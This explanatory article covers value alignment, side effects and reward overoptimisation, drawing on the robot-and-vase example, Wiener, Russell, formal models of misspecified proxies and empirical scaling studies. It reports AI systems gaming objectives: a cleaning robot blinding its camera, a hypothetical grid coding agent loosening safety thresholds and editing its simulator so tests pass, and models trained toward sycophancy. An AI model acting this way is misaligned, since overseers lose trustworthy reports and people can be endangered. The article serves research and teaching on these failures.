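# Value alignment and side effects: how AI systems that achieve their goals can harm people

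## What the problem is and where the idea came from

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue goals that agree with what people value. It arises because a system can achieve its stated goal exactly and still damage things the goal doesn't cover. The usual illustration involves a cleaning robot and a vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designers also reward speed, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer and the reward doesn't take vases into account.

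This case illustrates most of the field's basic vocabulary. The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions and carries them out. Its objective is the quantity or condition that its builders or users set it to achieve, and a reward function (or utility function) expresses that objective in numbers. Optimisation is the search for the actions that score highest. The robot's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the firm that runs the office. The firm wants the box moved and the office left intact. The objective "box across the room, quickly" covers only part of that, so it is a proxy objective, one that stands in for what people want. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that a system causes while pursuing its objective and that the objective neither rewards nor penalises.

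In an invented scoring scheme, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight route takes six seconds and scores 4, while the detour takes seven and scores 3. The robot would therefore break the vase to save one second, whatever the vase is worth, because the score doesn't count the damage. A penalty of 50 points for breaking the vase would make the detour score higher, but the designers would have to think of the vase beforehand, and also of the electrical sockets the robot might short out and the walls it might damage. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption.

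A machine can cause damage without having misaligned values. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that runs into a kitten's mess on the carpet and smears it across the living room. The Roomba follows a procedure that its designers expect to work most of the time, and it has no goal that could be wrong. A system that optimises is different because its own search for a way to reach its goal produces the harmful plan, such as a route that breaks a vase.

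Developers of today's language models often train a second model, the reward model, to supply the reward instead of writing it by hand. People rate the language model's answers, and the reward model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Predicted approval is also an imperfect proxy objective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this kind of training works well for teaching helpful behaviour, but too much optimisation for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic.

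### Side effects and their neighbours

Reward hacking is scoring well on the objective without doing the task the designers intended. If the cleaning robot is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it can earn full reward by switching off its camera and leaving the office dirty. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case, in which an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. They trace some reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

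Checking whether the robot did its task can reveal this kind of failure but miss a side effect. An inspector who looks at the office will find the dirt that the blind robot left behind, but one who looks only at the box will find it in the right place and miss any damage the robot did while moving it.

A system may also learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems would seek power over people, describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. The agent learned a second goal, collecting keys for their own sake, although keys had been a means to the reward during training. A designer checking the reward function would find no mistake in it, because the fault arose in learning.

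In deliberate misuse, the user asks the model to help cause harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of advice that helps a user carry out a violent act. Aligning the model more closely with the user would make this worse. OpenAI therefore wants its models to follow instructions except in specific categories, where they should refuse or give a safe reply.

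The boundaries between these problems are not always clear. In one example from the same document, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as pursuing the wrong objective because of a misunderstanding, and recommends asking clarifying questions. One could equally call the lost files a side effect of clearing the screen. Either a clarifying question or a penalty for irreversible changes might have prevented the loss.

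### From Midas to machine learning

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and a god grants the wish exactly as he states it, so his food and drink turn to gold too. The magic works, but Midas did not mention the things he took for granted, such as being able to eat and drink.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), applied this kind of story to automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by disputing the assumption that machines produce only what people put into them, so people can always step in and change their course. Wiener's counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and could beat their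 own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a rebuttal later that year.

Wiener then turned to tales in which magic carries out requests literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for the death of his son in a factory. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to direct advanced AI, later wrote out the broom's objective in numbers. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk by its director, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The apprentice's own values include those two scores and many others, such as minus 10 if the workshop floods,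 minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, and plus 0.2 if the result is funny. The list is left unfinished to show how much the broom's objective omits.

Wiener also gave industrial and military examples. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine for directing a nuclear war cannot learn from real ones, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of those games differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

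Wiener's warning was about machines that have an imperfect purpose and that people cannot stop in time. If people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere effectively once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". An imperfect purpose in a slow machine is only a nuisance, since someone will notice and correct it. Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is useless to people who lack the information to know when to do so. The condition that people cannot intervene is easy to lose when the warning is quoted. Slides by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which MIRI hosts, show the quotation beside King Midas under the heading "Value misalignment", with an ellipsis replacing Wiener's reasons why nobody could intervene.

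Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, did much to turn the warning into a research programme. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, linked Midas and the apprentice to a general claim about variables that an objective omits. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, he called for research on what he termed "value alignment". He argued that AI research had followed economics and operations research in taking the utility function as given from outside. Researchers worked on maximising it, and when the results were foolish they blamed the function, not the system. Russell asked why the system should be excused, when people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. In his view, a machine that converts the universe into paper clips has made stupid decisions, even if it carries them out brilliantly.

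Russell told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but should not count as conclusive. Although Midas stated his wish badly, Russell does not conclude from the story that people must learn to state wishes perfectly.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject into mainstream machine learning. Its authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought could lead to needless speculation. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They attributed some accidents, including side effects and reward hacking, to a wrong objective, and others to a good objective that is impractical to check often or a learning process that goes wrong.

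Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring to treat side effects as one general problem, rather than as separate mistakes for each system's designer to fix. First, side effects resemble each other more than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, and a factory robot should avoid very similar collisions. A method that taught one of them to leave its surroundings alone might therefore transfer to the others. Second, when designers specify "perform task X", they mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", and they cannot write down all those constraints for every task.

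They also expected side effects to be bad on average. People have arranged their surroundings at least roughly to suit themselves, so the present state of an office or a city partly reflects their preferences. A random change to it is more likely to make it much worse than much better. This reasoning is plausible, and it explains why one might discourage disturbance in general without knowing how much harm each disturbance would do.

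This argument has limits. The paper says only that the status quo "may" reflect human preferences, and in a neglected building or an unjust institution it may reflect them poorly. An optimising system also makes changes that help with its task rather than random ones, and those could be better or worse than chance. The paper acknowledges that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

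The term has since come into commercial use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies it to software agents, which face the same problem as the robot with the vase. When instructions are underspecified, the company expects agents to fill in the missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

### The argument in four premises

Together, these sources support a more modest argument than the best-known one about AI, which goes from misaligned goals to the disempowerment of humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains why sceptics resist the best-known argument. In the ordinary sense, a misaligned system is one with goals that people did not intend or would not want, such as a robot that breaks vases. The argument for disempowerment needs a much stronger sense, for instance that the system gives far too little weight to the disempowerment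 of people. The argument below needs only the ordinary sense.

1. The objective is incomplete. It covers some of what the principal and other people value and has no term for the rest.
2. The system optimises that objective. It picks the actions that score highest, even when they beat the alternatives by very little. (The agent that took to collecting keys is a reminder that training on an objective does not guarantee this.)
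3. The system can trade away whatever the objective omits. Where damage to an omitted thing improves the score, the damaging action ranks first, as the straight route did when it saved one second.
4. People cannot always correct the result in time. The system may act faster than they can follow, they may not know that anything is wrong, or the change may be hard to undo, as when an assistant sends an email or deletes a file.

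It follows that a system can achieve its objective and do lasting harm that nobody asked for, without malice and without a malfunction.

How much the other three premises matter depends largely on the fourth. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that developers could often fix faulty objectives without much harm in the meantime. If an advertising system fell into an obviously bad feedback loop, such as showing popular advertisements in ever larger type, its operators could catch the fault in testing or replace the system, and lose some revenue until they did. They were less confident about systems that directly control things such as industrial machinery, where people may be unable to oversee or correct the harm.

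## How a goal that leaves things out harms what it leaves out

Russell claimed in 2014 that when a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. Russell made both points in one sentence of a short comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on Edge.

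A simple example shows why one might expect this. Suppose a computer waters a greenhouse, its objective is the weight of the tomatoes, and its water tank also feeds a fish pond. Each litre it diverts from the pond adds a few grams of tomatoes. The objective doesn't include the pond, so the computer keeps diverting water until the pond is dry or the tomatoes can't use any more. If the pond had its own supply, watering the tomatoes wouldn't drain it, which is why Russell's claim is that this happens "often" rather than always.

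### A model with shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. A person values L attributes of the world, each measured by a number, and a higher number is always better. The person's utility function U depends on all L attributes, but the person can't list them all for the robot that does the work, so the robot gets a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

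A constraint function C determines which states of the world are possible. C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up more of the scarce resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. From an initial state, the robot moves through possible states. In the long run, it raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot searches.

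If a robot settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in that state (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the scarce resource this freed on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising. As with the vase, this is true however much the person cares about the omitted attribute.

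This alone does not prove that the person is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be good, since gains in other attributes might make up for an attribute at its minimum. To find out, one has to know the rate at which the robot exchanges one attribute for another.

### A recommender with four attributes

Their example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In the version used here, no attribute can go below zero.

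The designers use A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. The table shows one path the system could take. The example is simplified, and its numbers do not come from a real platform.

| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
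| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy is a good guide to the designers' utility, which rises from 16 to 20 as the proxy rises from 2 to 10. After that, utility falls while the proxy keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the proxy will see steady progress. The trade-off is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and utility falls by 1.86.

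The reversal happens because the capacity an attribute uses is the square of its value. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of capacity, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15, so extra capacity adds the most utility where an attribute is low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility added by giving an attribute a little more capacity its sensitivity. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a little capacity adds seven times as much utility when it goes to diversity as when it goes to revenue. The system still moves capacity from diversity to revenue, because diversity adds nothing to its score.

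Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of attributes the proxy could include, and in each case utility eventually dropped below its starting level. That result depends on a good starting point, though. If the system had begun at (0, 0, 10, 0), where utility is only 10, even the proxy's maximum would have been an improvement. The loss is also limited in this example because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero.

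### When the loss has no limit

If the attributes have no lower limit, the harm can be much greater. For example, suppose a world has two attributes, A and B, where utility is A + B, the proxy is A, and exp(A) + exp(B) can be at most 10. The term exp(B) is the amount of the resource that B uses, and it approaches zero as B falls.

When B is 0, B uses 1 unit and leaves 9 for A, so A and utility are both 2.20. When B is −5, B uses less than a hundredth of a unit, so A rises to 2.30 and utility falls to −2.70. When B is −100, utility is about −97.7, and A is still just below its limit of 2.303. The robot can always gain a little more A, so it keeps giving up ever larger amounts of B.

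Theorem 2 gives the conditions for this. It requires that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states at least that good be compact. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Under this condition, a low enough minimum value for any omitted attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility below any given level. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

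The proof again relies on one small trade. Because the collection is compact, it contains a state with the highest proxy value in it. From that state, the robot can give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain a little of one in the proxy. The new state is possible but has a higher proxy value than anything in the collection, so it lies outside the collection and must be worse than the chosen level. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually exceed the collection's highest proxy value, whichever search method it uses.

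Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, given some technical assumptions about the functions. As an attribute grows, each extra unit of the resource must add less utility through that attribute, and eventually almost none. A linear constraint has no diminishing returns. Suppose the recommender's four attributes had to add up to 20 (instead of their squares adding up to at most 100). The system would go to (10, 10, 0, 0), with both omitted attributes at their floors as Theorem 1 requires, but utility would still be 20 because each unit taken from one attribute would add one unit to another.

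Harm therefore depends on the trade-offs as well as the omission. The case with diminishing returns seems more realistic for most things people value, since a tenth hour of video in a day is usually worth less than the first. The result also assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a person who keeps revising the proxy can avoid the loss.

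### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, every attribute competes with every other for the same resource. In practice, an objective harms what it leaves out only when the two conflict, and sometimes they support each other. A shop that maximises its sales over ten years needs customers who trust it, so it has a reason to protect their trust even if its objective never mentions it. There may also be slack, as when a warehouse can speed up deliveries by tidying its shelves, without making anyone worse off.

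Such conflicts can be hard to foresee, even between goals that seem compatible, such as reducing outages and making an electricity grid safer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains a grid's software. Its proxy objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests.

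The low floor matters mainly for the claim that harm can be unlimited. Most physical damage has a worst case. A broken vase, for example, is worth nothing and can't lose any more value. But Theorem 2 is still alarming if the worst case is worse than people can tolerate, as it is when health or lives are at stake.

The harm depends heavily on how strongly the system optimises. In the recommender example, the designers would do best if the system stopped when the proxy reached 10. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information about people's values the designer can pass on, there is some proxy that, if optimised weakly enough, leads to better results than acting without any information about the surroundings or what people want. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how to find it. The designers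 of the recommender could not identify it by watching the proxy, which rises smoothly through 10 and on to 14.14.

Designers might instead ask for a moderate amount. A factory system could have a target of 15 widgets a day, with a score of −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. The best possible score is 0, so the system gains nothing by making millions. But output varies from day to day, and the expected score equals minus the variance of v, minus the squared gap between average output and 15. The system therefore still has a reason to make the variance as small as it can. If the factory averages exactly 15 with a standard deviation of 2, its expected score is −4. If the system cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers, the expected score rises to −0.25. How much harm this does depends on what the system can do to its suppliers,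 and on whether it pursues such small gains or stops once its score is good enough.

A more basic objection to Russell's claim is that it fits a textbook optimiser, which can set its variables to any values the constraints allow. A real agent has to move from one state to the next and learn how its surroundings work as it goes, and some steps permanently rule out others. A sensible agent would therefore avoid steps it might not be able to reverse, which would probably keep it away from many extreme values.

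The objection is fair, and it also counts against the assumption that the robot eventually gets its proxy as high as possible. But this caution protects only options useful for the agent's own objective. The office robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* loses no useful option when it breaks the vase, since it can still carry boxes just as well.

An agent's limited reach can even make the designer's job harder, according to Marklund and colleagues. They define the attainability of an outcome as the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. If each safe outcome is likely to be out of reach, the objective must list many safe alternatives so that at least one turns out to be possible. Their theorem sets a minimum for the information about people's values that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome,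 multiplied by the number of alternatives the list needs.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes to describe, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The conclusion relies heavily on those guesses. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1, that the safety threshold is 0.5, that an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01, and that no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The formula then gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. The theorem also assumes that knowing one outcome's value gives no information about another's. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing groups of outcomes with equal values, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. People's values are surely more regular than that, so the bound supports their warning but doesn't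 establish how much designers would have to specify.

### Goodhart's law in trained systems

Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once someone optimises them, describes the same reversal more loosely. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

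Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how quickly this happens when developers train a language model against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

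They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curves were regular enough to fit with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score is d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5 and return to its starting value at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results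 for n up to 60,000. Optimisation did less harm to the gold score when the proxy had more parameters or more training data.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy would not produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so the true score keeps rising.

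They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The two are similar, but the experiment does not identify an attribute that lost out because another took its resources, so the curves are better evidence for the rise and fall than for this explanation of it. Because the gold scores came from a model, the experiment also could not measure any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

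Some newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, can show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of gold scores. Another simple curve fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the shape. Correcting the objective for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

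#### Which errors do the damage

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the model for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They find that whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are.

If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that they become rare very quickly as they get larger, and are also independent of utility, relaxing the penalty leads to higher and higher utility. If they are heavy-tailed, large errors become rare more slowly, and the model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward by giving extremely overrated answers a tiny fraction of the time and ordinary answers otherwise. Its divergence then stays close to zero, but its utility is no better than before training. The penalty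 therefore fails to stop the model from exploiting the errors, though the outcome is milder than in Theorem 2, where utility keeps falling.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and with the larger one they also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the results looked like bell curves, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings to which the larger reward model would wrongly give very high scores. A language model that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Gao and colleagues had reached a divergence of only about 10 nats with 60,000 samples.

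This is reassuring, but the researchers measured the rewards and had to infer the errors from them. They also think that the errors are probably not independent of utility in practice, and that future systems' rewards could have heavier tails.

Some errors in a proxy do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of answers, so picking the top answer can't make things worse. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which, depending on the conditions, true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on how accurate the proxy is among the very best answers. This makes sense because a strong optimiser ends up choosing among the highest-scoring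 answers and hardly uses the proxy's scores for bad ones.

#### Whether more feedback helps

A proxy based on more human comparisons should be safe to optimise for longer. In the theory that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the model's divergence from the original model and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving further from the original model therefore helps only until the divergence roughly matches that logarithm.

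They tested the part about comparisons with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each one could reach. The square root of the logarithm fitted the results very closely, far better than a straight line did, though the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the comparisons were noisy.

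Because a logarithm grows slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40% by this rule. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a model in place of people, and they picked or reweighted existing answers without training a new model.

Developers can also collect fresh feedback during training and use it to update the proxy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried this with a proxy that predicted an expert model's scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert model, but the language model over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that learned from the expert's written comments as well as its scores was considerably more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models slows over-optimisation but helps less each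 time. It also reports that reward models which reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but often lose that advantage once a language model trains against them.

#### A shared budget in a trained model

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) turned out to include a resource that two attributes visibly compete for. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward counted case citations, legal jargon and length, but not whether the answer was correct. Each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed.

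During training, the responses grew until they reached the length limit. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy over all the questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model was only at chance level before training, so it didn't forget much law. When it gave an answer after training, it was right 65.7% of the time, although that covers only about 35 answers.

This closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account. The 256 tokens are the shared resource, and the answer line is the omitted attribute, which fell most of the way to its minimum. The demonstration is small, with one model and one training run, and few developers would choose a reward that ignores whether the answer is right.

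Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had reached the length limit before answering. A test with a higher limit would show which. They suggest asking for the answer first and ending the reward for length before the response reaches the limit, so that the response has room for the answer.

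## Why human values are hard to write down

An AI system can harm things people value if its objective leaves them out. A designer could try to list everything people value, rely on social norms to cover what the list misses, or have the system work out people's values by watching them, but all three are harder than they look. Even with a perfect method, someone would still have to decide which of a person's wishes count and what to do when people disagree.

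### Listing everything that matters

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, describes a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that changes how likely different futures are. It can't interpret English, so he identifies his mother by holding her photograph up to its scanners, and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The building explodes, and the blast throws her out. If he had also required her to be alive, she might have survived with terrible injuries, and a rule against injuring her would still not have protected the neighbours.

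*Value is complex and fragile* compares writing down human values with baking a cake. No recipe warns the cook against adding squid or using gamma radiation, because cooks already know not to. A machine without that common sense would need an endless list of such warnings.

Yudkowsky claims that no short computer program could describe what people want. However, *complexity of value*, a summary of the idea, rules out only solutions that are both simple and "non-meta". A short "meta" instruction, such as to find out what people want and do it, might still work if a machine could follow it.

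Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that losing just one part of it could make the future worthless. His best-known example is boredom, the wish not to repeat the same experience over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

One objection is that a rough specification may be good enough, since these stories assume a system that optimizes very strongly for its objective. Suppose the pump only rules out futures in which the mother is still inside after 20 minutes. If, among the remaining futures, those in which firefighters carry her out outnumber those in which an explosion throws her out by 99 to 1, the pump will probably save her. But suppose it also doubles the weight of a future for every five metres between her and the building. An explosion that throws her 70 metres further than the firefighters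 would carry her gains 14 doublings, a factor of about 16,000, which makes it about 165 times as likely as the rescue.

The loss also depends on the kind of mistake, and omitting an attribute can be worse than underweighting it. In the earlier recommender example, leaving diversity and well-being (C and D) out of the proxy cut utility from a possible 20 to 14.14. If the designers had included all four attributes but given C and D half their correct weight, the system would have settled at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where utility is about 19.

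A similar result holds even if losing one attribute ruins everything, as in the boredom example. Suppose utility is the product of the four numbers, which has a maximum of 625. The proxy with the wrong weights yields a utility of 400, while the one that omits C and D yields 0.

This tolerance depends on diminishing returns. If the four attributes just had to add up to 20, the system would put everything into A and B even when C and D had half their proper weight. With diminishing returns, designers could get many weights wrong as long as their list of values included everything important. That is still difficult, because they can adjust a weight they guessed badly but may never notice an attribute that nobody thought of. Language models may have learned much of the list from human writing, but that doesn't mean they will pursue what people value.

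### Relying on norms to fill the gaps

People routinely hire one another without listing everything they care about. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function with a contract between a principal and a human agent. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, which real contracts almost never do. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

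Contracts and reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, and trying to cover more of them takes time and money. Courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify, just as engineers can't reward behaviour they don't know how to measure. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

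Economists have found that when part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable part less. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may improve its driving.

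Their main argument again uses the example of the robot and the vase. Suppose a firm hires a person to move the boxes. The contract pays her for each box and has no term about vases. When a vase appears in her way, she walks round it, because courts and social norms have in effect added a term to the contract. If she breaks the vase, the firm might deduct its cost from her pay or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty.

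For a robot to do the same, it would have to predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose programming one community's norms into the robot, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, but the patients may care a great deal if they believe that breaking a sacred vase will anger the gods and make recovery less likely.

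Designing a robot to consult social norms when a new situation arises is more practical than writing a complete list of human values. But people obey norms partly because they fear the penalties, and a robot has no wages or reputation to lose. Its designers would have to give it a motive to follow norms as well as knowledge of them. Courts also tend to fill gaps in contracts after something has gone wrong. This works for a broken vase, which a worker can pay for, but not for harm that nobody can undo. And a community may condemn harmless conduct or tolerate cruelty, so a robot that perfectly predicted the community's reactions could still behave badly.

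### Inferring values from behaviour

Another approach is to let the system learn values by observing what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the system has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

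A person's policy, π, is the full pattern of their behaviour. A planner, p, turns the person's reward function, R, into that policy, including all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

For example, suppose Tom chooses salad over cake. At least three explanations fit.

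| Explanation | Reward for salad | Reward for cake | How Tom chooses | What he would want served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Salad |
| Always wrong, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake |
| Indifferent, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes salad whatever the rewards are | Either |

The explanations predict the same choice but lead to different advice about how to help Tom. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which one is right, because each explanation can cover every choice he ever makes. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

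When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Turning the rational explanation into the one where Tom is always wrong takes little more than two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so the two programs are about equally long. The explanation with no reward is also among the simplest, since it consists of little more than a description of the behaviour.

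A realistic account of a person would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

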